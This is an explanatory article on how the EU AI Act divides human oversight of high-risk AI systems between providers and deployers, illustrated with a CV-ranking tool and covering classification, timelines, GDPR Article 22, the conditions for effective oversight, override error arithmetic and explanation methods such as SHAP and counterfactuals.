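# Human oversight of AI systems: what providers must build and what deployers must do

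## The two roles in the EU AI Act

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system while it runs and can intervene to prevent or reduce harm. The company that uses an AI system has often bought it from another company, and the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, divides oversight between the two. The seller must deliver a system that people can understand, override and stop, and the buyer must assign competent people to do so. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its oversight duties start to apply only in December 2027.

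A vendor might sell a CV-ranking system to an employer that uses it on 1,000 applications a day. The software scores each application against the job description and shows the employer's recruiters a ranked list. The recruiters can open any file and overrule the ranking, but the model runs on the vendor's servers, where the employer cannot inspect or change it. If good candidates keep ranking at the bottom, it is not obvious which company should have noticed.

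### High-risk systems and the check before sale

The EU AI Act requires no human oversight for most AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, and sets no rules for the many systems that pose minimal risk. Limited-risk systems mainly have to be transparent, for example by telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. High-risk systems, one level below the banned practices, are lawful, but the companies that make them and the companies that use them both have strict duties.

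A system can enter the high-risk class by two routes, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain. The first runs through existing product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws cover and that an outside body must assess before sale. Medical devices, toys and lifts are typical of the products concerned. The second route runs through a list of uses in Annex III of the Act, which spans eight areas:

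- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Within each area, only the uses that the annex names count as high-risk. Recruitment is one of them, so the CV ranker is high-risk under the annex.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use for which the provider says it is meant. This includes the specific context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. So if a vendor's terms of service exclude hiring but its product demonstration ranks job applicants, the Commission would still treat the system as high-risk. It would do the same for a general-purpose tool whose maker presents it as fit for almost anything and does not consistently rule out the listed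 high-risk uses.

The AI Act applies the EU's product safety method to software. The EU has long required manufacturers of products such as lifts and toys to show that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. Similarly, the provider of a high-risk AI system must complete a conformity assessment, which demonstrates that the system meets the Act's requirements, and then affix the CE marking to indicate that it does. For a hiring tool, the provider carries out this assessment itself, without an outside inspector. The European Commission notes, in the part of its draft on listed uses, that a system need not be in use to count as high-risk, and that it must already conform when the provider places it on the market or puts it into service.

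A pre-sale check can cover only part of human oversight. It can show whether a CV ranker has a control for reversing a score and whether the manual explains what the score means, but not whether a recruiter will have the time or authority to use that control two years later. The Act therefore also has to place duties on the organisation that uses the system.

### Provider and deployer

The Act calls the two parties "provider" and "deployer", and the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the legal definitions. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. A vendor that outsources all its programming and sells the result under its own brand is therefore the provider. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use,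 so an employer that builds a CV ranker in-house and runs it on its own applicants is both provider and deployer.

A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. The Commission's 2021 proposal called this party the "user", and so did commentary from those years. The European Parliament's negotiating text, available from Digital Policy Alert, uses "deployer". The new term is better because "user" suggests the individual operating the system, while the law is aimed at the organisation behind that individual.

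The definition depends on the word "authority", which Article 3 does not explain. The European Commission has since interpreted it in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November 2026, according to *Label Me This* (2026) by the American law firm Jones Walker. Under the guidelines, an organisation has authority over a system if it takes responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is actually used. This "does not necessarily require technical control" over how the system operates. The employer in the example is therefore the deployer, even though it cannot change the model, because it chose to rank applicants by machine and decides which vacancies go through the ranker.

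According to the Commission, employees who act under their company's instructions and control are not themselves deployers, and a company remains the deployer when contractors or freelancers operate the system on its behalf. So the deployer's legal duties stay with the employer and do not pass to the recruiter who works through the ranked list, even though the recruiter may well be the overseer (the person to whom the deployer assigns human oversight). The Commission also says that a company is not a deployer if it commissions an advertising agency and takes no decisions about whether or how the agency uses AI. By the same reasoning, if an employer hands a vacancy to a recruitment agency and leaves the choice of tools entirely to the agency, the deployer would probably be the agency, not the employer.

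This reading probably also applies to high-risk hiring tools, although the Commission wrote the guidelines for Article 50, which concerns transparency. The guidelines are also not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, Article 3 defines "deployer" once for the whole regulation, and it is hard to see how "authority" could mean one thing for a chatbot and another for a CV ranker.

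The roles can also change. Under Article 25, an employer can become the ranker's provider, for example by putting its own brand on it.

### Design and staffing

The EU AI Act divides human oversight between providers and deployers through two provisions. The first, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures appropriate for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

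The second provision, Article 26(2), requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). "Authority" here means the overseer's standing inside the organisation, for instance whether a junior recruiter may put a low-ranked candidate through to interview. The word has a different sense in the definition of a deployer. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use, which explain how to use and oversee the system. Regulators can fine providers and deployers that fail to meet their obligations.

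The deployer's role depends on the provider's. The provider must identify both kinds of measure in Article 14 before the sale. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities, but for the purpose of implementing "the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". In the hiring case, the vendor might build in a control for reversing a score and specify that a recruiter should look at a sample of low-ranked applications. The employer would decide which recruiters do this and when, and would have to make sure they are competent to do it. If the vendor specifies no such sampling, it is much less clear that Article 26(2) obliges the employer to introduce it. The employer must still assign competent overseers, but their duties depend heavily on what the vendor specified in advance.

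### Why a human in the process does not change the class

A vendor might object that its product should not be classed as high-risk because the software only makes recommendations and a recruiter decides. Many companies describe their tools this way, and the Commission considered the argument in its draft guidelines of May 2026.

According to the European Commission, whether a system falls under Annex III depends on whether its intended purpose includes one of the listed uses. Adding a person to the process cannot change the system's purpose or the area in which it works, so it does not affect the classification. Human oversight is a requirement that a system must meet once it is classified as high-risk.

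There is one opening. Article 6(3) contains what the Commission calls a filter, which lets a provider exempt a system that falls under a listed use but poses no significant risk, typically because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To use the filter, the provider must show that the system does one of four things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete
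- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review
- it performs a preparatory task ahead of an assessment

The kind and degree of human involvement can help show that a task is procedural or preparatory, or that it only improves finished human work. But a provider cannot make a system low-risk just by requiring that a human take part.

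The CV ranker fails this test for several reasons. Software that converts applications into a common file format or sorts degrees into standard categories may count as preparatory if it doesn't evaluate them, but scoring or ranking applicants is already an evaluation. The ranker also fails if it "appreciably influences the decision-making process", for example by producing a shortlist, even if it doesn't decide who gets hired. One of the Commission's own examples of a high-risk system is a job-matching and ranking tool whose outputs recruiters may "review, override, or supplement". The tool is still high-risk despite the recruiters' discretion because its scores remain a primary input to the decision. Finally, a system that profiles people can never use the filter. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, and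 a tool that predicts from a CV how well a person would suit a job almost certainly does that.

The vendor's argument has some merit. The filter depends on how much a system influences decisions, and a ranking would have little influence if recruiters judged every application afresh. But a provider cannot know before the sale whether its customers' recruiters will work that way, and the pressure of 1,000 applications a day makes it unlikely. The Commission's reading also closes a loophole. If a nominal reviewer were enough to take a system out of the class, companies with the most careless reviewers would escape the rules that require good ones.

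This reading is provisional. The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and its consultation ran until 23 July. The compliance firm Secure Privacy reports that the Commission intended to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, but as of early December no final version appears to have been published. Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts, though the national authorities that enforce the Act will probably use them as a starting point.

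### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 do not bind anyone yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including the CV ranker, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, whose amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. Other parts of the Act already apply, including the bans, the transparency rules and a duty on AI literacy that the Omnibus reworded.

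A main reason for the delay was that the harmonised technical standards were not ready. Once the Official Journal has cited one of these standards, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for providers, and were still developing the others. Companies should not count on a second postponement, because Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards being finished.

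The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, or of Article 13, which governs the information a provider must give the deployer. It did change how they apply to some regulated products. Under the full text on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 may give way to product laws that protect people at least as well. Those ranges include Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 26, so the provider's oversight duties could in principle shrink for some products while the deployer's stay the same. The Omnibus also moved machinery into the group of products to which most of the Act does not directly apply. Neither change affects hiring tools.

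A rule on older systems may matter more to the employer. The Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant starting date only if their design changes significantly after it. This exemption applies to all "operators", a term that includes both providers and deployers. If the vendor launches its CV ranker in 2026 and never significantly redesigns it, neither the vendor nor a private employer will have the oversight duties described here, even in 2030. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Vendors that keep reworking their software may lose the exemption quickly, but authorities and courts have yet to rule on how much change counts as significant.

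## What makes human oversight effective

Article 14 of the AI Act does not define what it means to oversee a system "effectively". In the hiring example, the employer could give a recruiter the ranked list and a working control for reversing scores, and the recruiter could still miss good candidates ranked at the bottom. Whether the recruiter improves the rankings depends on what they know, what they want and how much time they have, and on how many good rankings they spoil for each bad one they correct.

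### What counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar in Germany. Under this framework, monitoring a system and intervening to reduce risk count as human oversight only if they are deliberate. A recruiter who happens to spot an odd ranking is not yet an overseer, because the employer must first designate someone for the role, train them and give them a place in the organisation.

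Approving each decision is a different activity. A recruiter can sign off hundreds of rejection letters a day without monitoring anything.

Auditing is different again because it examines past decisions. An audit might reveal that the ranker marked down applicants with career breaks throughout last year, but an auditor cannot stop this morning's list. The distinction is not sharp, however. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, count a weekly review of logs as involvement in the running system, provided the reviewer can change how the system behaves next.

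Explaining a decision afterwards, for instance to a rejected job applicant, does not by itself change the decision, but it can affect oversight indirectly. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) suggest in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people who expect to justify themselves may pay closer attention. They also warn that an overseer who must file a report after every override may let bad outputs stand.

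### Gates and switches

People in the field often describe a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop" of an automated process. Baum and Laux complain that "in the loop" covers everyone from an annotator who labels training data to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose a causal test instead. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them.

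The employer could set up the CV ranker so that no rejection letter goes out until a recruiter clicks "confirm", which makes the recruiter a gate. Or it could send the letters at six o'clock unless a recruiter pulls a file, which makes the recruiter a switch. An influential scale of automation levels places these arrangements side by side, as levels 5 and 6, as if the second only gave the machine slightly more authority. Baum and Laux argue that the recruiter's role differs in kind between them, because in the second arrangement the letters go out even if the recruiter does nothing.

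The label depends on which process it describes. The ranking runs automatically, while an invitation to interview may need a recruiter's signature, so the same recruiter can be on the loop for the ranking and in the loop for the invitation.

The effect of oversight also depends on when it happens. A recruiter who watches the list as it appears, or who checks a batch of decisions before the employer releases them, can still change the outcome. A manager who reads the logs every week can only affect later decisions. Someone who sets rules in advance, for example that the software may never reject an applicant on its own, limits which decisions the software can make. Baum and Laux call this last mode anticipatory and think it may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to correct in the moment.

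They draw their main claim from the causal test, which is that an overseer, as such, is not a necessary step in each decision. Oversight means supervising a process and stepping in when it goes wrong. Someone who must click for the process to run is part of what an overseer has to supervise, so a compulsory click adds no oversight. A recruiter who confirms every letter without reading it is only a required step in the process. A recruiter who watches attentively and never intervenes may be an excellent overseer, because they would have stepped in if an output had been bad.

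The claim follows partly from how Baum and Laux define oversight, and they say they do not set out to interpret the AI Act's own terms. The Act does not fit their scheme perfectly, because its article on human oversight includes a gate. Under Article 14(5), at least two people must generally confirm a match by a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it. But those two people are not necessarily watching whether the system has begun to produce worse matches, so the distinction between the two roles remains useful even where the law mixes them.

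In practice one person will often hold both roles. Sterz and colleagues describe the conflict this creates for a human resources manager, who wants to interview only the best candidates but, as overseer, may have to correct an unfair ranking by inviting people who look weaker on paper. Baum and Laux see two partial remedies. The employer can have someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions, and designers can make the system show where the recruiter's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

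### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

An older EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with safeguards authorises it, or if the person has consented to it.

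Read naturally, Article 22 of the GDPR requires a person somewhere in the chain of decision. Baum and Laux point out that a perfunctory review can satisfy that wording, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires a means of intervening that someone is ready and able to use. Well-run intervention may protect job applicants better than a recruiter who approves each decision with little thought.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since made a human's rubber stamp a poor defence under the GDPR as well. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to meet future payments. SCHUFA passes the score to a bank, which formally decides on the loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, in the words of the ruling as reproduced by the law firm Michalsons.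 It sent the case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption permitted the practice.

According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the CJEU treated the score as the decision because the Wiesbaden court had reported that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU also worried that if only the bank's final step counted, people could lose their right to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. The law firm Bristows adds in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the individual never invokes it.

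Complying with the AI Act therefore does not settle whether the employer complies with the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a decision can count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if provider and deployer have met their oversight duties and the responsible person has real power to decide differently. If recruiters routinely invite the top 50 applicants and almost never open a lower-ranked file, a court could well treat the ranking as the decision. The SCHUFA case concerned a score from an outside agency, so applying it to a tool the employer runs itself is a modest inference.

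"In almost all cases" is an awkward test of oversight, because if a ranker is right 95% of the time, a conscientious overseer will also accept almost all of its outputs. A regulator would need evidence beyond a high rate of agreement to tell careful checking from rubber-stamping. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the time stamps of oversight decisions for signs of inattention.

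The wording of Article 22 may yet change. The Commission has proposed a rewrite in a Digital Omnibus on data rules, separate from the one that amended the AI Act. The first compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, which had not yet adopted its own position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026).

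### Four conditions and who controls them

Both laws leave open what an overseer needs in order to do any good. Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, lawyers, psychologists and philosophers, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. Someone can reliably avert a risk only if an action that averts it is available, if they know about the risk and the action, if they can carry the action out, and if they want to. That gives four conditions, which the paper treats as necessary and jointly sufficient:

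- **Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot this may take a stop button. For software that assesses university applications, it may be enough that a member of staff can disregard the recommendation. A control that is broken, or an objection that the organisation ignores by default, gives only the appearance of power.
- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. It need not be perfect.
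- **Self-control** is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Lack of sleep can destroy it, and so can a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. An overseer who uses the override to push down applicants of colour has the first three conditions and fails on this one.

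Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions are also what makes a person morally responsible for an outcome. An overseer who lacks power, knowledge or self-control is therefore ineffective and, on their account, not morally to blame. They don't mean this as a theory of legal liability. All four conditions can be met to different degrees, and "effective" means effective enough for the context.

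The vendor and the employer control different conditions. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight and match them to the conditions. Five of the factors concern technical design, such as options to intervene, understandable outputs and a tool that selects which cases to review. In their scheme these five support causal power and epistemic access only. Self-control and fitting intentions depend on the overseer's training, motivation and exhaustion, on the design of the job and on conflicts between roles. Applied to the CV ranker, the division looks roughly like this:

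| Condition | What the vendor can supply | What the employer can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A control that really reverses a score | Permission to use it, and enough time |
| Epistemic access | Readable inputs and outputs, explanations, warnings | Training and recruiters who know the job |
| Self-control | Little directly, though a sensible pace and good alerts may help | Manageable hours and varied work |
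| Fitting intentions | Almost nothing | Incentives and a role without conflicting goals |

So a vendor could do everything within its power and still have almost no effect on two of the four conditions. The AI Act's list of what overseers must be able to do covers power and knowledge fairly well, but Sterz and colleagues find little direct equivalent to fitting intentions, since the law regulates conduct rather than motives. The prospect of fines gives companies a reason to care, but it doesn't necessarily give the recruiter one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on workshops, takes up the same four conditions. It acknowledges that designers may not be able to stop an ill-intentioned overseer, but argues that satisfying, motivating work makes good intentions more likely.

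Gaube and colleagues build on the four conditions and make them more practical. For monitoring, they ask whether the relevant information is available, and whether the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. For intervention, they ask whether the overseer is able to act and whether the action is feasible. They don't list self-control and intentions separately, but treat attention as part of noticing and willingness as part of being able to act. Their feasibility condition also covers the effort, money and delay an intervention involves, which Sterz and colleagues treat more lightly. For example, these burdens may keep a recruiter from halting the ranker in the middle of a hiring round, even if the recruiter has full authority to do so.

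The newer framework also divides oversight into several layers. One person corrects individual outputs in real time, others look for patterns across many decisions and can have the system retrained, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. In the hiring example, this would involve the vendor again after the sale, because only the vendor can change the model. But adding overseers doesn't always improve oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring case, they found a risk that two formally appointed overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people carry responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

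### When overrides add errors

Sterz and colleagues judge oversight by the overseer's situation, while Gaube and colleagues judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. An overseer with authority, training and good intentions can still fail by the second measure, because people who overturn wrong outputs also overturn right ones.

Suppose that the CV ranker gives a yes-or-no verdict on each applicant, and that a fraction *e* of its verdicts is wrong. The overseer catches a fraction *h* of the wrong verdicts and mistakenly overturns a fraction *f* of the correct ones. Every override flips the verdict, so a wrong one becomes right and a right one becomes wrong. Without oversight the error rate is *e*. With oversight it is *e*·(1 − *h*) + *f*·(1 − *e*): the errors the overseer missed plus the errors the overseer introduced. Oversight reduces errors only if

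*h*·*e* > *f*·(1 − *e*)

In an illustrative case, a ranker handles 1,000 applications a day, with *e* = 5%, *h* = 40% and *f* = 10%. The ranker alone makes 50 errors. The overseer catches 20 of them and misses 30, but also overturns 95 of the 950 correct verdicts, which leaves 125 errors a day. At this rate of detection, the overseer reduces the total only if *f* is below about 2.1%, which means overturning fewer than 20 correct verdicts a day.

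The more accurate a system is, the better its overseer must be at telling wrong verdicts from correct ones, because the formula requires *h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*. With *e* = 5%, the overseer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong verdict as a correct one, and the recruiter above is only four times as likely. With a ranker that erred 20% of the time, the same recruiter would correct as many errors as they introduced. If the ranker erred only 1% of the time, the recruiter's *f* would have to be below about 0.4%. Being more suspicious may not help, because a suspicious overseer is likely to overturn more correct verdicts as well as more wrong ones.

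Choosing which cases people review helps more. Suppose that a tool flags 100 of the 1,000 applications and that these include 30 of the day's 50 errors. If the recruiter reviews only those, with the same *h* and *f*, they catch 12 errors and introduce 7, and the total falls from 50 to 45. Sterz and colleagues include such preselection among their design features, and in hiring the vendor would usually be responsible for building it. The vendor can also estimate *e* before the sale, but it cannot know *h* and *f*, which depend on the employer's staff and working conditions.

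Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which the AI Act does not require. Wrongly overturning a rejection may waste an hour of the employer's time on an interview, while a wrong rejection that nobody catches may deprive an applicant of a job. With the figures above, oversight is still worthwhile if each error caught matters more than 4.75 times as much as each error introduced. But an overseer can also wrongly reject a suitable candidate, which is the same kind of error as a wrong rejection by the system. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that Article 14 warns only against over-reliance on machines (automation bias), which may push providers to encourage too many overrides, to the detriment of deployers and the people they judge. They allow that this could be a deliberate choice to put human autonomy first and accept some human error.

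People may also disagree about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a vendor that promises a selection rate for every group of at least 80% of the highest group's rate. An employer with ten female and ten male applicants invites three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the vendor's rule. The employer may still judge the process fair, and inviting one more woman would have closed the gap. Discrimination law does not adopt the vendor's threshold either. For such decisions, *e*, *h* and *f* are only as reliable as the standard used to define an error.

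### Evidence on people and AI together

Experiments on people working with AI are consistent with the arithmetic. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 effects from over 100 experimental studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

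Most of the AI in those studies was not generative, so the result might have been out of date. The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 effects from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI clearly beat people without it (*g* = 0.53). Where experimenters also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out the outlying experiments shrinks that loss to −0.20.

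Results varied widely between studies, and the researchers caution against using these averages to predict the outcome of any particular use. The checks on the AI pipeline were also small. The researchers reviewed 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI agent agreed with 83% of the decisions on full papers. Even so, two largely separate bodies of evidence, one of them on much newer systems, support the same conclusion.

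Applying these findings to oversight takes some care. In most of the experiments, people use AI to do a task, which makes them closer to gates than to overseers. The experiments also measured average performance, whereas oversight exists largely for rare and serious failures. Gaube and colleagues rank a team that outperforms both of its members as the most demanding form of effective oversight, above spotting errors and taking over when a system fails, but the AI Act does not require it. An overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy but prevents a disaster once a year may be well worth having. That argument is weak for the CV ranker, because its harm consists mostly of many ordinary mistakes.

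In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the labour, for example by taking different parts of a task. The analysis presents this as a hypothesis to test, since studies that divided the work may differ in other ways too. Sterz and colleagues describe a related method called conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has one member, the decision goes through automatically, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. Restricting the choice in this way made decisions more accurate for certain tasks.

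Of the 451 experiments in the 2026 analysis, only 54 also tested the AI on its own. An employer can easily leave out this test too. A trial that compares recruiters using the ranker with recruiters working unaided will probably show an improvement, and the employer may take this as proof that its oversight works. To find out whether the recruiters' overrides help, the employer would need to record what the ranker would have decided alone and check a sample of the cases where the recruiters disagreed with it.

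## What the provider must build into the system

An employer can check its recruiters' overrides only if the vendor has built the software to store the ranker's original results. Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers the provider's part in oversight, lists what an overseer must be able to do with a high-risk system and mostly leaves the choice of tools to the provider.

Under Article 14(2), oversight should reduce the risks of both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The vendor of a CV ranker can easily foresee that a busy employer will reject everyone below a certain score, regardless of the manual. The vendor should therefore hesitate to offer a button that rejects 900 applicants at once.

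### Built in or handed over

Under Article 14(3), in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider can build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The provider of a hiring tool could build a screen that holds back every rejection until a recruiter has opened the file, or it could write in the instructions that a recruiter should read 20 rejected applications a day.

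The choice matters a great deal to applicants. Suppose the ranker rejects 950 of 1,000 people a day and 3% of those rejections are wrong. A daily random sample of 20 rejections has about a 46% chance of including a wrong one on any given day and about a 95% chance over a five-day week, so an attentive recruiter would probably notice a problem within a week. But the sample covers only about 2% of rejected applicants, so it catches very few of the wrong rejections. The built-in screen covers all 950, although recruiters may well open the files without reading them.

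Article 14(3) does not say which kind of measure comes first, but that is a weak reason for a vendor to leave everything to its customers. Article 14(1) requires the system itself to be designed so that people can effectively oversee it, and instructions to a customer's staff cannot stop software that runs on the vendor's servers. The limits of "technically feasible" are less clear. The phrase does not mention cost, so a vendor that finds a control too expensive would presumably have to argue that it is out of proportion to the risk, since Article 14(3) also requires measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

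Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, doubt that the Act ties the provider's choice closely enough to the deployer's abilities. They worked from the provisional agreement of early 2024, under which the provider must give "due consideration" to the knowledge and training it can expect the deployer to have. They think this requirement is too easy to satisfy, because a reasonable guess apparently suffices, and they question whether such flexibility suits high-risk systems. But a vendor may sell the same candidate-ranking system to a hospital group and to a firm with one part-time recruiter, and a more specific rule would probably fit one of them badly.

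Leaving oversight measures to the deployer can also hide a weak product. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, some of which were unsafe or wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) reports that the providers assumed oncologists would catch such errors. But many oncologists lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system. Article 14(2) aims oversight in particular at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, including accuracy. A vendor that knows its ranker marks down candidates for career breaks should therefore fix the ranker before asking recruiters to compensate.

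### Monitoring and uncertainty signals

Article 14(4) lists five things overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Under point (a), they must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". A CV ranker might give 200 applicants an identical score, lose the second page of every scanned CV, or slowly start to favour one university. A recruiter who reads files one at a time would probably miss all three faults, which show up in aggregate figures such as week-to-week changes in the spread of scores or the share of files the software could not read.

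Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), explains Article 14 paragraph by paragraph in a non-binding guide for companies. In one example, a system proposes how much public aid families should get. The officials in charge should see how often the system correctly predicted social exclusion and how consistently it treats similar families. Technicians need the same information in technical form, and families should get an explanation in plain language.

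Accuracy is harder to display in hiring because an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed. A dashboard that counts only successful hires can show good results even if the ranker regularly screens out good applicants. The vendor could add a function that selects a few low-ranked applicants at random for interview and records how they do.

Individual outputs can carry a warning too. The European Union paper recommends confidence scores, which estimate how likely an output is to be right. A score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 60% of the verdicts marked "60% confident" are correct. A calibrated score lets the software send doubtful cases to a recruiter, the kind of preselection that made oversight worthwhile in the earlier calculation.

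However, AI systems often cannot assess the limits of their own abilities, and a system can give a wrong result with high confidence for a kind of CV it has rarely processed. Even a system that detects high uncertainty will carry on unless someone has built a way to hand the case to a person. The European Union paper gives the example of a welfare system that should alert an official when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. Simple rules like this one do not depend on the model's estimate of its own certainty, and a CV ranker could use them to flag unreadable files or contradictory dates.

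Under point (b), overseers must also stay aware of automation bias. AESIA suggests a test mode in which the system makes deliberate errors to check which overseers notice.

### How interpretation tools work

Point (c) requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the available tools. For example, the recruiter sees that an applicant scored 90 and wants to know why.

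Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs that produced it. A widely used method, SHAP, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for sharing a joint gain among players. It takes every order in which the inputs could become known, notes how much the score changes when each one arrives, and averages the changes. With *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! · (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

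The sum runs over all sets *S* of inputs that leave out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's average score given only the inputs in *S*.

Suppose that the average applicant scores 40 and that the model uses only experience and a certificate. For one applicant, the model's average score is 60 given only her experience, 50 given only her certificate, and 90 given both. Experience adds 20 points if it is added first and 40 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 30. The certificate adds 10 or 30, so its share is 20. The shares and the starting average sum to her score, 40 + 30 + 20 = 90. But a recruiter who reads "certificate: +20" may think that she would score 70 if the certificate were missing from her file, when the model would give her 60. The averaged shares hide the fact that the two inputs reinforce each other.

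LIME, another attribution method, makes small changes to the inputs, records how the score changes, and fits a simple formula that holds only near the case being explained. It can give a different breakdown from SHAP for the same applicant.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change in the input that would have altered the result, for instance "with two more years of experience, this applicant would have been shortlisted". AESIA recommends counterfactuals for interpreting outputs. They can quickly expose a bad criterion, for example by showing that an applicant would have been shortlisted without a 14-month career break. But most results have many possible counterfactuals, and the software selects which one to show, so it may show that the applicant lacked a certificate and leave out the career break.

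If the ranker runs on a language model, it can also explain its rankings in prose. Such explanations are the easiest to read but the hardest to trust, because they are only more text the model generates and lack the defined mathematical relation to its scores that a SHAP value has.

Providers can avoid some of these problems by choosing a model that people can read directly, such as a points table or a small decision tree. The European Union paper says that many scholars prefer such models for high-stakes decisions, but that there is often a trade-off between performance and explainability. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whose work the paper cites, disputes that trade-off, particularly for data with meaningful, well-structured fields. A CV is partly free text, so the vendor might use a language model to extract facts such as years of experience, and a published formula to turn them into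 a score. A recruiter could then check each fact against the CV.

### Whether explanations help people spot errors

Most experiments have not found that explanations make people better at catching AI mistakes. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants based on patient descriptions, some of which came with a machine recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices overall. The clinicians chose significantly worse when a recommendation was wrong and its explanation was limited but easy to understand. The patients were fictional, but the clinicians were the kind of expert overseers the AI Act calls for.

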